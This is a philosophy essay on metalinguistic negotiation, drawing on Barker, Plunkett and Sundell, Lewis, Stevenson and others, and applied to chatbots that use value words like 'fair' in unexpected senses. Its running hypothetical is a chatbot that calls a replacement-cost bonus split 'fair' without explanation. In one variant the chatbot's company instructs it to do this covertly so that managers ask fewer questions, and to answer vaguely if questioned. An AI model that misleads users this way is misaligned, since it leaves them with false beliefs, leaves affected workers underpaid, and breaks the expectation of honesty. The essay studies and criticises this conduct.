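# Overt and covert metalinguistic negotiation by AI conversational agents

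## How people argue about a word by using it

A metalinguistic negotiation is a dispute in which people press rival views of how a word should be used by using it in conflicting ways. When a botanist says that a tomato is a fruit and a chef says that it isn't, neither is mistaken about tomatoes, but they disagree about what "fruit" should cover. They argue about that by applying the word or refusing to apply it, often without realising that they are arguing about a word. The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell named the phenomenon in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013) and argued that many quarrels about values may take this form.

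Chatbots now take part in such arguments. People ask them whether a rent increase is fair or whether a joke did harm, and a chatbot can hardly answer without using "fair" or "harm" in a particular sense. If the person asking would not have expected that sense, the chatbot may explain it (overt use) or leave it unexplained (covert use). Philosophers disagree about how much this difference matters. Some regard covertly adjusting a word's meaning as a normal part of conversation, while others regard it as a kind of manipulation. Some of those who object to covert use think that explaining the sense would solve the problem, and others disagree.

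### Conveying a standard by using the word

The basic mechanism is metalinguistic usage, which means using a word partly to convey how to apply that word. The linguist Chris Barker describes it in *The Dynamics of Vagueness* (2002). Someone who says "Feynman is tall" normally informs the hearer about the height of the physicist Richard Feynman. Barker imagines a party where Feynman stands in plain view. A visitor asks what counts as tall in this country, and the host replies that, around here, Feynman is tall. The visitor can already see Feynman's height, so she learns instead that the local standard for "tall" is no higher than that.

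Barker makes the point exact by treating a conversation as a set of possibilities that the speakers have not yet ruled out. Each possibility fixes Feynman's height and the cut-off for "tall". Suppose everyone knows that the cut-off is 180 centimetres, but Feynman's height could be 183, 181, 179 or 177. Accepting "Feynman is tall" rules out 179 and 177, so the hearer learns about Feynman. Now suppose everyone can see that he is 181 centimetres tall, but the cut-off could be 184, 182, 180 or 178. Accepting the same sentence rules out 184 and 182, so the hearer learns about the word. If all these possibilities are open at once, the hearer learns something about both. Barker takes this mixed case to be the normal one.

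So what a hearer learns from the sentence depends on what she already takes as settled. She learns nothing about the cut-off for "tall" from sentences such as "Bill is six feet tall" or "Bill is taller than Feynman."

In Barker (2013), *Negotiating Taste*, two people roughly agree on John's height but disagree about whether he is tall, because the cut-offs one would accept do not overlap with those the other would accept. Measuring John will not settle the disagreement. Common usage settles clear cases, such as the tallest player in the NBA, but in the middle of the range no speaker has more authority than another over where the standard lies. Even if one of them polled the whole neighbourhood, the other could still hold out, at some risk of using the word differently from everyone else. Whoever accepts that John is tall must also accept that anyone taller than John is tall.

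### Sorting disputes

Plunkett and Sundell took up Barker's idea to attack a familiar philosophical argument. According to this argument, if two people really disagree about whether an act is "right", they must mean the same thing by "right", because otherwise they would only be talking past each other. Plunkett and Sundell reply that people can disagree through what they convey as well as through what their sentences literally mean. In their first example, both speakers mean the same thing by their words. One says that there is one proton in the nucleus of a helium atom, and the other says no, there are two. On a common theory of number words, "one" literally means "at least one", so both statements are true. The speakers still disagree, because the first has conveyed that there is exactly one.

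They call a dispute canonical when the literal contents of the two statements conflict, and non-canonical when the conflict lies in something the speakers convey by other means. A metalinguistic dispute is a non-canonical dispute in which the speakers put forward views about a word by using it. These disputes are descriptive when the speakers disagree about how people use the word, and normative when they disagree about how people should use it. Two residents might have a descriptive dispute if they gave Barker's visitor different answers about the local standard for "tall". Plunkett and Sundell (2023), in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, treat "metalinguistic negotiation" as another name for the normative kind.

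In Plunkett and Sundell's most everyday example, two cooks, Oscar and Callie, taste the same pot of chili. Oscar says that it's spicy and Callie says that it isn't. The chili tastes the same to both of them, and there is no local standard for "spicy" that either could be reporting. But cooks stop adding spice once they agree to call a dish spicy, so the choice of word decides whether they add more. Oscar could have made the same point explicitly by saying that they ought to use "spicy" in a way that applies to this chili. Plunkett and Sundell hold that the disagreement is equally real either way.

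Proponents of metalinguistic negotiation have mostly tried to show that a metalinguistic reading of some dispute is plausible. That is enough to block the inference that two speakers who disagree must mean the same thing by a word. They have rarely tried to prove that a particular dispute is a negotiation of this kind.

### Whether a horse can be an athlete

The case that philosophers cite most often comes from sports radio. In *Cheap Contextualism*, Ludlow (2008) recalls hearing listeners call the New York station WFAN to complain that a list of the fifty greatest athletes of the 20th century included a racehorse, Secretariat. The host defended the choice. Ludlow points out that nobody would have changed sides if Secretariat had run a little faster or been able to throw a baseball, so this is not a borderline case like whether John is tall.

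Plunkett and Sundell simplify the quarrel to two speakers, one of whom says that Secretariat is an athlete while the other says that he is not. Both know his races, his speed and his prizes. One of them regularly applies "athlete" to animals and the other never does, however much they learn about the animal. Plunkett and Sundell take this pattern as good but not conclusive evidence that the two mean different things by the word. If so, each of them says something true in his own sense, and they disagree about which sense "athlete" ought to have in a conversation about sporting greatness.

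A well-known objection starts from the view, held by many philosophers, that a word's meaning depends on its history, the practice of the community or the nature of the thing described, and not on the individual speaker. On that view, the two speakers share one meaning of "athlete" and one of them is simply wrong. Plunkett and Sundell reply that anyone who says this about the Secretariat case needs an argument strong enough to outweigh the evidence of how the two speakers use the word. Their disagreement alone is not enough, because a difference over usage would also explain the disagreement.

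The speakers could settle the dispute in a minute by replacing "athlete" with two phrases, "human competitor" and "competitor of any species". Plunkett and Sundell give a reason for refusing. People hold whoever counts as an athlete in a certain esteem, and sometimes pay them for it. This esteem need not be part of the word's definition. It can be a social fact about the word, so that it goes to whichever concept the word is used to express. A speaker who accepted the paraphrase would then give up what he was arguing for. On the radio the audience matters too, since thousands of listeners already have feelings about "athlete" and none about "competitor of any species".

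### Two definitions of torture

The second case, where more is at stake, is a policy debate in which one person says that waterboarding is torture and another says that it is not. Plunkett and Sundell suppose that the first speaker follows the United Nations, which counts as torture any act that inflicts severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish. The second follows a former practice of the US Justice Department and counts only acts that cause pain at least as severe as that of death, organ failure or the lasting loss of an important bodily function. The two may agree on every detail of what interrogators do to the prisoner.

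The narrower definition comes from an August 2002 memo by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A*. Lawyers there interpreted "severe" pain in the federal torture statute as extreme pain, "equivalent in intensity" to the pain that accompanies a serious physical injury, such as organ failure, though the injury itself was not required. The office sent a second memo of the same date, *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (2002), to the CIA's acting general counsel. In it, the lawyers concluded that a plan for questioning a prisoner named Abu Zubaydah, which included the waterboard, did not violate the statute. The Justice Department withdrew the first memo in June 2004, and the Office of Legal Counsel later identified its interpretation of "severe" as one of the points in doubt.

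Lawyers who define "torture" in a memo are talking about the word. An official who relies on the memo and says only that waterboarding is not torture is using the word, and a listener who has never seen the memo gets no hint of the definition. Plunkett and Sundell say that such a speaker conveys, without literally stating it, that this way of using "torture" suits moral and legal discussion, and hence that waterboarding is unproblematic in the relevant sense.

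The philosopher Matthew Shields objects that this account treats both sides as debating in good faith. Plunkett and Sundell reply that their account does not require good faith. The motives they list for joining a metalinguistic negotiation include browbeating or silencing an opponent, and promoting a view without being accountable for asserting it.

"Athlete", "torture", "fair" and "harm" are value terms, words that praise or condemn as well as describe. How people use these words matters more because anything the word is applied to also receives its praise or blame. Using "tall" for everyone over 170 centimetres would slightly change how people talk about coats and doorways. But if people stopped calling waterboarding "torture", the practice would attract a good deal less blame, even though nobody had given a reason to think it less bad.

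### A fair split of a bonus

In an invented case, a manager asks a chatbot for the fair way to split a $9,000 bonus among three workers, who put in 50, 30 and 10 hours on a project. Two obvious answers are to pay $100 for each hour worked or to give everyone the same amount. The chatbot replies, without explanation, that the fair split is $6,000, $2,000 and $1,000. It has used "fair" to mean "in proportion to the cost of replacing each worker". Replacing them would cost $12,000, $4,000 and $2,000, or $18,000 in all, so each worker gets half of their replacement cost.

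| Worker | Hours | Split by hours | Equal split | Cost of replacement | Chatbot's "fair" split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 50 | $5,000 | $3,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| Second | 30 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Third | 10 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

The second worker would get $3,000 on either ordinary reading of "fair", and so loses $1,000 either way. The loss is easy to overlook because the third worker's share exactly matches the split by hours, and the three sums fall in the same order as the hours. A manager in a hurry could mistake the division for a split by hours with a small adjustment.

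Replacement cost is a revisionary sense of "fair" here, meaning one that departs from every sense the hearer, in this case the manager, would ordinarily expect. Whether a sense is revisionary depends on the hearer, and an economist who studies pay might well have had replacement cost in mind. If the chatbot had silently chosen the equal split, it would have picked one of the senses that the manager already thought possible, which is roughly what Barker's host does for his visitor when he narrows down "tall".

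Barker's account also suggests why she might not notice. She thinks she knows well enough what "fair" means, and she lacks the figures. She is like the hearer who knows the cut-off for "tall" and is waiting to learn Feynman's height, so she has no reason to treat the reply as information about the word rather than the bonus.

The second worker is $1,000 short whether or not the chatbot's answer is true. The answer is false if the community fixes the meaning of "fair" and has nothing like replacement cost in mind. It may be true in the chatbot's own sense of the word if one extends Plunkett and Sundell's treatment of "athlete" to a chatbot that repeatedly applies "fair" as this one does.

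### Degrees of openness

In the example, the chatbot used a word in a revisionary sense without saying so. This is unflagged use, whether or not anyone meant to hide the change. Perhaps the chatbot picked up the sense from many documents by pay consultants in its training data, and nobody planned the change.

Concealed use is unflagged use in which someone intends the hearer not to notice. Suppose the company selling the chatbot had instructed it to divide bonuses by replacement cost and call the result fair, because managers then ask fewer questions. The manager would see the same words on her screen. Only the company's intention makes this concealment, and she could not discover it by rereading the reply.

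In marked use, the speaker uses the word in the revisionary sense and tells the hearer what that sense is. The chatbot might have written, "By 'fair' I mean in proportion to what it would cost to replace each person, which gives $6,000, $2,000 and $1,000." People often do this. Ludlow says that speakers may borrow a sense another group has settled on as long as they signal it, with a phrase such as "by the standards of" or with air quotes. The manager who reads the marked reply knows what the figures are based on, but they are still labelled "fair", with whatever approval the word brings.

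An open proposal is an explicit suggestion, with reasons, to use a word in a certain way, and the hearer may refuse it. Here the chatbot would write something like: "I suggest counting replacement cost towards what makes a bonus fair, because you would find the first worker hardest to replace. If you would rather go by hours, the split is $5,000, $3,000 and $1,000." This leaves the choice with the manager, whereas the marked reply informs her of a choice the chatbot has already made. The philosopher Nat Hansen analyses such proposals as speech acts with their own conditions.

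### A negotiation with one party

In each of Plunkett and Sundell's disputes, both sides know that they disagree. Plunkett and Sundell allow that speakers may not realize they are negotiating over a word, and may vigorously deny it when a philosopher tells them so. But the callers to WFAN knew that they disagreed with the host about Secretariat, and Callie knew that Oscar wanted the seasoning to stop. Each could answer back, even if they misunderstood what the dispute was about.

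The manager may not know that there is anything to dispute. She asks a question, gets three figures and pays them out. Nobody has used "fair" in a way that opposes the chatbot's use of it, so the exchange contains no dispute and, by the definition, no negotiation, only one metalinguistic usage that nobody has answered. The second worker would object, but he isn't in the conversation. There is also no equivalent of the radio audience, who heard both the callers and the host and could compare how they talked.

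Ludlow observes that people sometimes come to agree on a word through argument, and sometimes because one of them asserts something and the others defer. Deferring can be sensible. Most people who can't tell a beech from an elm are content to leave the distinction to someone who can. People may also decline to defer, as cooks do when they go on calling tomatoes vegetables despite what botanists say. Both responses require a person to notice that someone is asking her to change how she uses the word, and the manager hasn't noticed this.

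She can act on the chatbot's answer without uptake, that is, without coming to use or understand "fair" in the chatbot's sense. She pays out the $6,000, the $2,000 and the $1,000 and still means by "fair" what she meant before. If the second worker complains, she will tell him that the split was fair, using the word as the two of them always have, and her claim will be false.

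## The view that unflagged use is ordinary speech

A defender of unflagged use can admit that the chatbot's answer will lead the manager to tell the second worker something false, and still deny that anyone manipulated her. People often stretch or narrow the meanings of words without saying so, their listeners adjust, and hardly anyone complains. On this view, the chatbot gave poor advice about a bonus and the remedy is better advice, but it had no duty to say which sense of "fair" it was using. The case for this view draws on several philosophers, most of whom were writing about other topics.

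### What hearers supply

In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) compares a conversation to a baseball game. At every moment a baseball game has a score, in which Lewis includes the balls, strikes and outs, and what a player may do next depends on that score. A conversation has something similar, which includes what the speakers take for granted, how strictly they are speaking, and which cat they mean by "the cat".

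Unlike a baseball score, the score of a conversation usually changes to make what a speaker says acceptable. A batter who walks to first base after three balls instead of four has broken the rules, and no umpire will add a ball to make the walk legal. But suppose someone says "All Fred's children are asleep" to people who have never heard of Fred having children. The remark is acceptable only if Fred has some. If nobody protests, everyone present now takes it for granted that he has. It would then be odd for the speaker to add "and Fred has children", because the hearers already assume it.

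Lewis calls this accommodation. If someone says something that is acceptable only given an assumption or standard that is not yet part of the score, that assumption or standard becomes part of the score at that moment. He adds that this happens only within limits and, for assumptions, "provided that nobody objects".

Standards for applying words shift in the same way. If someone says that Italy is boot-shaped and no one objects, they have lowered the standard of precision, and "France is hexagonal" will then pass too. If someone denies this and points out where Italy differs from a boot, they have raised the standard, and "France is hexagonal" no longer passes. Neither speaker mentions standards. A speaker can change what a word applies to just by using it, and hearers who don't object have gone along with the change.

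Lewis's examples mostly concern words that were loose to begin with. Ludlow, who reported the calls about Secretariat, thinks the looseness goes much further. In his view, speakers work out the meanings of even ordinary nouns as they talk, building small temporary vocabularies with their conversation partners. Psychologists have observed pairs of people doing something like this in the laboratory. If Ludlow is right, speakers adjust some meaning in most sentences without saying so, and a duty to flag each adjustment would halt conversation. He doesn't think these adjustments are always friendly. He calls fights over words "lexical warfare", which Hansen, in *Metalinguistic Proposals*, treats as closely related to metalinguistic negotiation.

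### Accepting a concept

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whose work Lewis drew on, has a more exact model of what hearers go along with. He calls the assumptions that speakers know they share the "common ground", and represents it by the possibilities those assumptions leave open. In his model, the possibilities differ only in what the world is like. Barker also let them differ in the cut-off for "tall". In *Conceptual Exploration*, the philosopher Rachel Rudolph (2021) extends the model to choices of concept by pairing each way the world might be with a way of assigning concepts to words.

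Her main example is a dispute about Pluto. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union redefined "planet" to require that a planet be much more massive than anything else near its orbit. Pluto's orbit crosses Neptune's, so it no longer qualified. Ann says Pluto is a planet, Ben says it isn't, and Ann replies that she doesn't accept the astronomers' definition.

| Pluto | Sense of "planet" | "Pluto is a planet" |
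| --- | --- | --- |
| As it is | Before 2006 | True |
| As it is | Astronomers' 2006 definition | False |
| Much larger, and clear of Neptune's orbit | Before 2006 | True |
| Much larger, and clear of Neptune's orbit | Astronomers' 2006 definition | True |

Ann and Ben both know what Pluto is like, so they have already discarded the last two rows. If Ben accepts Ann's remark, only the first row remains, and they will use "planet" in the old sense for the rest of the conversation. If Ann accepts Ben's denial, only the second row remains. Accepting both remarks would leave no rows, which is how Rudolph explains their disagreement. In Stalnaker's original model they have nothing to disagree about, because they may agree on every fact about Pluto, the astronomers' decision and each other's preferences.

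On this view, an unflagged use is a proposal about how to use a word, which hearers can accept by continuing the conversation. Rudolph sees no limit in principle on which sentences can work this way. A person whose friends keep telling him to buy a smartphone could reply, "My laptop is a smartphone." She thinks his friends would take this as something of a joke, because none of them seriously regards the meaning of "smartphone" as that open to revision.

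### Speakers who do not know they are negotiating

Concealed use requires someone who intends the hearer not to notice it. A speaker who hasn't realised that she is using a word in a disputed way can't intend this. If most metalinguistic negotiators are like her, most unflagged use is at least innocent of concealment.

The philosopher Herman Cappelen doubts that so many people could be so wrong about their own conversations. His objection is to the whole theory of metalinguistic negotiation, and Rudolph (2023) discusses it in *Contested Metalinguistic Negotiation*. If Ann and Ben say they are arguing about Pluto, and both deny a philosopher's claim that they are really arguing about the word "planet", Cappelen counts their denial as evidence against the claim.

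Plunkett and Sundell reply that people are often mistaken about their own minds, including their motives for joining a dispute. They see no reason to expect people arguing over a word to know themselves better than people doing anything else, and they think they can explain why speakers resist the description without giving it up.

Rudolph adds that in some disputes any theory must hold that somebody is mistaken. In 2019 the *New York Times Magazine* published the 1619 Project, a collection that places slavery at the centre of American history. In it the journalist Nikole Hannah-Jones wrote that protecting slavery was one of the primary reasons why the colonists declared independence. A group of historians demanded corrections and described the errors as "matters of verifiable fact". Hannah-Jones and the magazine's editor treated the claim as a matter of interpretation. Rudolph supposes that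 both sides agree about what the various colonists thought of slavery, and disagree only about how many of them must have had a motive for it to count as a motive of "the colonists". If she is right, the historians misunderstood what kind of dispute they were in, and if she is wrong, the project's defenders did.

This makes it believable that many speakers are unaware of what they are doing with a word. It also means the argument does not excuse a speaker who knows exactly what she is doing.

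### Words on which every use takes a side

Some words may have no neutral use to depart from. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) imagines a bowling championship without points or judges, in which "the champions" are whoever plays the game best. One team has perfected the speed of its bowling and another the direction. Each team's supporters call it the champions, and none of them is confused, because they all admire the same earlier teams but rank the qualities of their play differently. No general principle can settle who is right, but a wavering supporter who sees a brilliant display of fast bowling may have a good reason to change sides.

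Gallie thinks that "art", "democracy" and "social justice" work like this. People use these words to praise an achievement with several parts. They can rank the parts differently, and the achievement can change with circumstances in ways nobody could predict. Rivals keep using the same word because they all claim descent from the same exemplar, as many political movements do from the French Revolution. In *When I say … essentially contested concept*, Bowker (2026) finds the same pattern in medicine, where two camps with different ideas of "professionalism" both claim the physician William Osler as their ancestor.

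Gallie finds only two main conceptions of social justice. One rewards merit, giving each person what he has earned. The other treats work as co-operation and shares the product so that everyone who takes part can live decently. These are close to the two obvious ways of splitting the $9,000, by hours worked and equally, so a chatbot that answers the manager's question with one set of figures takes a side, whichever set it gives. It could explain that by "fair" it means "what each person has earned", but people also disagree about what counts as earning something, so the explanation would need explaining in turn. A rule that speakers must mark every contested use would therefore be impossible to follow.

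That argument works for the choice between hours and equal shares. It is much weaker for replacement cost, because a speaker can flag an unexpected sense without flagging every disputed one. Gallie's definition also requires each party to know that others contest its use of the word, and to have some grasp of their standards. He says that to use such a word is to use it "both aggressively and defensively". He expects arguments to improve when people see rival uses as permanently valuable criticism of their own. In his example of supporters of rival teams, a wavering supporter can change his mind for a good reason because he has watched more than one team.

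### Following a cue

A hearer who doesn't notice that a word is being used in a new sense may still be responding to a reason, if an argument about nudges carries over to words. A nudge steers people by changing the setting in which they choose, without removing options, changing incentives or giving explicit reasons. For example, when employers raise the default rate of pension saving, employees save more because they tend to accept the default. Critics say that nudges bypass reasoning and so threaten autonomy.

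Neil Levy (2019), in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, denies this. He argues that people treat a default as an implicit recommendation, and that following a recommendation is reasonable. In one of his examples, 54% of lung specialists given a description of a patient said they would order a CT scan. Others learned that an emergency doctor had already ordered the scan, though nobody had yet performed it, and only 29% cancelled it. The experimenters blamed an irrational bias, since an existing order doesn't change the patient's symptoms. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence about what the patient needs.

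Applied to words, the argument would be that a speaker who calls something fair without comment implicitly recommends using "fair" that way. A hearer who adopts that use treats the speaker as someone likely to have reasons, much as the lung specialists treated the emergency doctor. The philosopher Eve Kitsik, who is more troubled by unflagged revision, has replied to Levy.

Levy sets limits of his own. He says poor defaults and misleading frames subvert people's autonomy as lies do, by giving them bad reasons, even though defaults and frames don't bypass reasoning. In *Bad Beliefs* he describes how people fake the cues that others sensibly rely on. Opponents of climate science, for example, set up a "Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change", whose reports copied the format and sections of the official panel's. A reader who trusts reports in that format may reason well and still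 end up with a false belief.

The comparison with the lung specialists also fails in one respect. They knew that the emergency doctor had recommended a scan. The manager knows that the chatbot recommends three sums of money, but not that it recommends a sense of "fair". Her trust in it is reasonable enough, but it leads her to believe that the split is fair in her own sense of the word, and the reply gives her no evidence for that.

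### Hearers who can answer back

The hearers Lewis describes can object, and the team supporters in Gallie's example know that the other teams have supporters too. Rudolph says outright that hearers will understand a metalinguistic use as the speaker intends only if they realise that the word is up for discussion, which she thinks they usually do, at least implicitly. This is awkward for the defence as a whole, because it needs hearers to realise that a word is being negotiated while speakers don't, and in most conversations the same people are both speakers and hearers.

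Accommodation doesn't even require that the hearer be free to object. In another of Lewis's examples, a slave does only what his master permits. Whatever the master says is forbidden becomes forbidden because he said it, and the rule has no proviso about objections. Lewis names coercion, deference and common purpose as reasons someone might accept this arrangement. He also notes that standards of precision rise more easily than they fall, and warns against treating a change as progress merely because it is hard to reverse. Accommodation explains how a new sense takes hold, but not whether anyone was entitled to introduce it.

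Plunkett and Sundell's own list of motives makes it hard to argue that unflagged use is innocent because it is ordinary. People may want to browbeat an opponent, dodge responsibility for a view, agree on terms for a joint inquiry, win a political campaign, show which group they belong to, or have fun arguing about whether a hot dog is a sandwich. All of this is ordinary speech, even when a browbeater doesn't believe in the usage he is promoting. The list does support the narrower claim that unflagged use is not manipulative in itself, since the same sentence can serve any of these motives.

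In *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, Marques (2017) says that a theory of disagreement about values must distinguish disagreement from attempts to manipulate people into sharing one's view. She imagines an art critic who calls a painting beautiful because he is infatuated with the painter. The painting is beautiful, but that isn't why he says so. Marques objects that nothing in the idea of a metalinguistic negotiation excludes his case. The company that wants its chatbot to call a split fair, because managers then ask fewer questions, is in the critic's position, since its reason for using the word has nothing to do with fairness.

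In some settings people openly press loaded words on an audience, which is tolerable because an opponent is there to answer. Hansen recalls the 1975 trial of a Boston physician who had performed an abortion. The prosecutor said "baby" throughout and the defence lawyer said "fetus". Neither could have expected to persuade the other, but the jurors heard both words and could hardly have missed that the choice mattered.

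### One user at a time

The problem is that the manager has never seen the replacement costs, not that the conversation is private. Oscar and Callie were also alone when they argued about the chili, but Callie had tasted it, so she could tell that Oscar was using "spicy" more freely than she would.

Parts of the defence do apply to her case. Like any other speaker, a chatbot has to leave most of its assumptions unstated, and it can't avoid choosing between contested senses of "fair". She can also object easily by asking what "fair" means here at any point, with no radio host to cut her off and no colleague to offend. For a user who notices the shift, a chatbot may be a better partner for this kind of argument than most people.

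Rudolph's model shows why a user who doesn't notice is in a different position. The manager knows the hours, and neither of the senses of "fair" she has in mind gives $6,000, $2,000 and $1,000. If she did the sums, she would find the reply false in every possibility she considers open, and would have to reject it or ask about the word. If she doesn't, she will probably make the reply acceptable by supplying a fact, perhaps that the first worker had the harder job. She has then accommodated the chatbot just as Lewis describes, but she has acquired a belief about the workers that nobody gave her grounds for, rather than a new sense of "fair".

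Nothing later in the conversation is likely to correct this. Ball (2018) argues in *Lewisian Scorekeeping and the Future* that, on Lewis's theory, what a speaker has said depends partly on how the conversation goes afterwards. Here the conversation ends, and the manager pays the workers. Other managers may get the same sense of "fair" in separate conversations, where none of them will hear another manager object.

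How much this matters depends on what the user asked for. Rudolph imagines someone who says that Sam, an adult citizen, isn't an eligible voter, and who explains when challenged that he counts only landowners. Rudolph accepts that the speaker is now arguing about a word, but she thinks his opponent can still be right to reject the sense he chose, and that speakers sometimes intend a word to have whatever sense some fact, such as the law, determines. Anyone who asks a chatbot whether she is an eligible voter means the legal sense. If it said no because she owned no land, nobody would excuse the answer as ordinary negotiation over a word's meaning. No statute defines a "fair" bonus, so the chatbot had more freedom in interpreting the manager's question, but not unlimited freedom.

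## The view that unflagged revision is manipulative

Critics of unflagged revision can accept that people often change what a word covers without saying so. They worry especially about value terms, which still convey praise or blame after what they cover has changed. C. L. Stevenson's *Persuasive Definitions* (1938) described this long before the literature on metalinguistic negotiation.

### Keeping the praise and changing the meaning

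Stevenson distinguishes a word's descriptive meaning, which determines what it applies to, from its emotive meaning, the approval or disapproval it arouses. A persuasive definition gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning without changing its emotive meaning much. Its purpose, conscious or not, is to redirect people's attitudes.

He imagines a community in which "cultured" once meant widely read and acquainted with the arts. People admired these qualities, so the word became a compliment. They then began to use it for people who had only some of these qualities, until nobody was sure whether a cultured person had to know about the arts. One member values reading and museums only as ways of developing imaginative sensitivity. He announces that the real meaning of "culture" is imaginative sensitivity, although nobody has ever used the word in exactly that sense. If the others go along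 with him, they will admire sensitive people more and well-read people less, even though he has told them nothing new about either group.

The word had already grown vague, so the change seems natural and hearers don't notice that someone is influencing them. Stevenson thinks that noticing would make them self-conscious and spoil the effect. Once the new use becomes a habit, it also keeps the new attitude in place. He doesn't think a definition achieves much alone, since persuasion seldom works on people who weren't already close to changing their minds.

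This speaker states his definition but passes it off as what the word has always meant. The words "real" and "true" often signal such definitions. Stevenson quotes a character in Aldous Huxley's novel *Eyeless in Gaza* who mocks the brewers' trade papers for recommending "true temperance", which allows several whiskies after dinner.

Other speakers give no definition. For example, some nineteenth-century critics said that Alexander Pope was "not a poet", using "poet" in a very narrow sense that let them deny him an honour and so encourage people to disregard him. Stevenson calls this a persuasive definition "tacitly employed", and it is a clear case of unflagged use.

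One of Stevenson's examples is close to the manager's bonus. Someone suggests that a "just" wage is the wage that supply and demand would eventually produce in a perfect market. Stevenson says this definition hides its persuasion well because it sounds like detached economics, although people who do well under present conditions will like it better than people who don't. Replacement cost is also a market measure, and a chatbot that calls a split based on it fair gives that split the approval that managers normally give to an equal split or one based on hours.

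The manager is worse placed than any of Stevenson's hearers, though, because the manager hears only the three sums. The people in Stevenson's imaginary community are at least told to admire imaginative sensitivity, and readers of the critics could open a volume of Pope and decide whether to stop calling him a poet.

Stevenson writes that to point out persuasion "is not necessarily to condemn it". Pope's critics may have had in mind a real difference between Pope and Milton that readers had overlooked. Jeremy Bentham defined justice by the greatest happiness of the greatest number, and Stevenson counts this as persuasion too, though he plainly admires the democratic ideals it serves. He objects when people mistake persuasion for neutral analysis and then look for a proof where none is possible.

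Stevenson also describes what can happen when people do notice that they are using a word differently. Two people who mean different things by "just" may both be right about a law in their own senses, like the two speakers who disagree about Secretariat. He thinks facts can still help them agree on a sense. If one of them counts equality as part of justice and learns that equality has further effects he dislikes, he may stop counting it. But they can't begin this argument until they notice the difference in meaning.

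Stevenson also held that moral words work mainly by influencing attitudes, a theory that many philosophers reject. Introducing a Spanish translation of the paper, Oya points out that the analysis of persuasive definitions doesn't depend on that theory. It requires only that a word can keep its evaluative charge when its factual meaning changes.

### Influence that the hearer cannot see

Stevenson explains how a persuasive definition works but says little about whether it wrongs the hearer. One answer is that it does when it is covert. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to understand what was affecting their decision.

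Susser and colleagues contrast manipulation with persuasion, which offers reasons to think about, and with coercion, which removes every acceptable option but one. Persuasion and coercion are both open, since the person usually knows what the other is trying to do. People who have been manipulated find out later, if ever, and then feel played. People normally take the influences on them into account when they decide, but they can't do this with an influence they don't know about. Susser and colleagues treat deception as only one kind of manipulation. A manipulator who wants the house clean might tell a partner, falsely, that the partner's mother is coming to visit, or play on the partner's guilt instead.

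The account fits the version of the bonus case in which the company told its chatbot to call the replacement-cost split fair because managers then ask fewer questions. The company intends this effect, the manager doesn't know about it, and the plan depends on her taking a familiar word at face value. Taking words at face value is hardly a defect, since nobody could hold a conversation without doing it, but a manager is easier to steer when she is in a hurry and has never seen the replacement costs.

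It is less certain whether she could easily have found out. She could have multiplied 30 hours by $100, or asked the chatbot what it meant by "fair". An honest chatbot would have told her. But asking wouldn't have helped if the company had also instructed its chatbot to reply vaguely about each worker's contribution. So on this definition, the same three sums could be manipulation or merely poor advice, depending on how the company told its chatbot to answer her question.

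The account also requires an intention. If the chatbot picked up its sense of "fair" from pay consultants' documents and nobody planned anything, nobody manipulated the manager, unless manipulation can be unintentional. Other philosophers doubt that secrecy is what matters. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation is only sometimes hidden. Susser and colleagues suspect that apparent cases of open manipulation, such as an obvious guilt trip, are mostly failed attempts at covert manipulation. They also allow that some manipulation is justified. For example, they think that putting the healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, but that the benefit may outweigh the harm.

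### A false impression about the word

Another complaint is that unflagged revision misleads the hearer. When someone uses a common word without comment, the hearer is entitled to assume he means it in one of its usual senses, because she has no other evidence of what he means. If he departs from all of those senses without saying so, he gives her a false impression, even if what he says is true in the sense he has in mind.

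In *Linguistic imposters*, Kazankov and Yi (2024) make this complaint about new uses that people mistake for established ones. "Critical race theory" was the name of an academic theory about how laws and institutions sustain racial oppression. From 2020 on, many Americans applied it to almost any teaching about race in schools and workplaces. Christopher Rufo, who did much to spread this use, said publicly that he wanted people to read "something crazy in the newspaper" and think at once of critical race theory. Kazankov and Yi object that such campaigners present a new use as one "that has been around all along", so hearers accept it without asking whether the change is good, and the campaigners don't have to defend it.

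They contrast this with unannounced changes that people notice. The first sellers of oat milk didn't propose widening the meaning of "milk", but shoppers understood that the carton held no dairy, and courts have repeatedly found that such labels don't mislead reasonable consumers. In another example, a man says that a woman's place is in the kitchen and someone answers, "So you are a misogynist." If he thinks misogyny is a personal hatred of women, the answer will bewilder him, and he may ask what the word is supposed to mean. The philosopher Rachel Sterken recommends jarring uses of this kind as a way to start a discussion. By this reasoning, an unflagged revision is misleading only when the hearer doesn't notice it.

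The manager's belief that the split is fair in her own sense of the word is a false impression of this kind. The complaint doesn't require that the company planned this or that the manager had some weakness, so it still applies if the chatbot merely picked up its sense of "fair" from pay consultants. It also explains why the second worker has a grievance against the chatbot as well as the manager, who repeats the falsehood to him in good faith.

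The complaint is harder to state for a hearer who eventually adopts the new sense. Suppose the manager consults the chatbot for months and comes to mean replacement cost by "fair". Her belief that the split is fair is then true in her own sense. The only false belief she may still have is that people have always used the word this way. Kazankov and Yi can reply that this belief stopped her from asking whether the change was good. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the complaint about who decided what she would mean, rather than about falsehood.

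### Control over one's own beliefs

Kitsik takes up that question in *Epistemic paternalism via conceptual engineering*, and chooses cases in which the people changing the word mean well. Conceptual engineering is the deliberate assessment and revision of concepts or word meanings. Some conceptual engineers hope to improve how other people think by changing the words they think with. For example, they might try to get rid of an insulting word for Germans because it brings to mind the false idea that Germans are cruel.

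Kitsik argues that a person has grounds to object to even a well-meant attempt to improve what she believes or pays attention to if the following conditions hold. Those making the attempt deliberately shape how she forms beliefs, relying on assumptions about how her mind works. They don't consult her, or they ask her and ignore the answer. She could also reasonably regard the attempt as violating her authority over her own beliefs.

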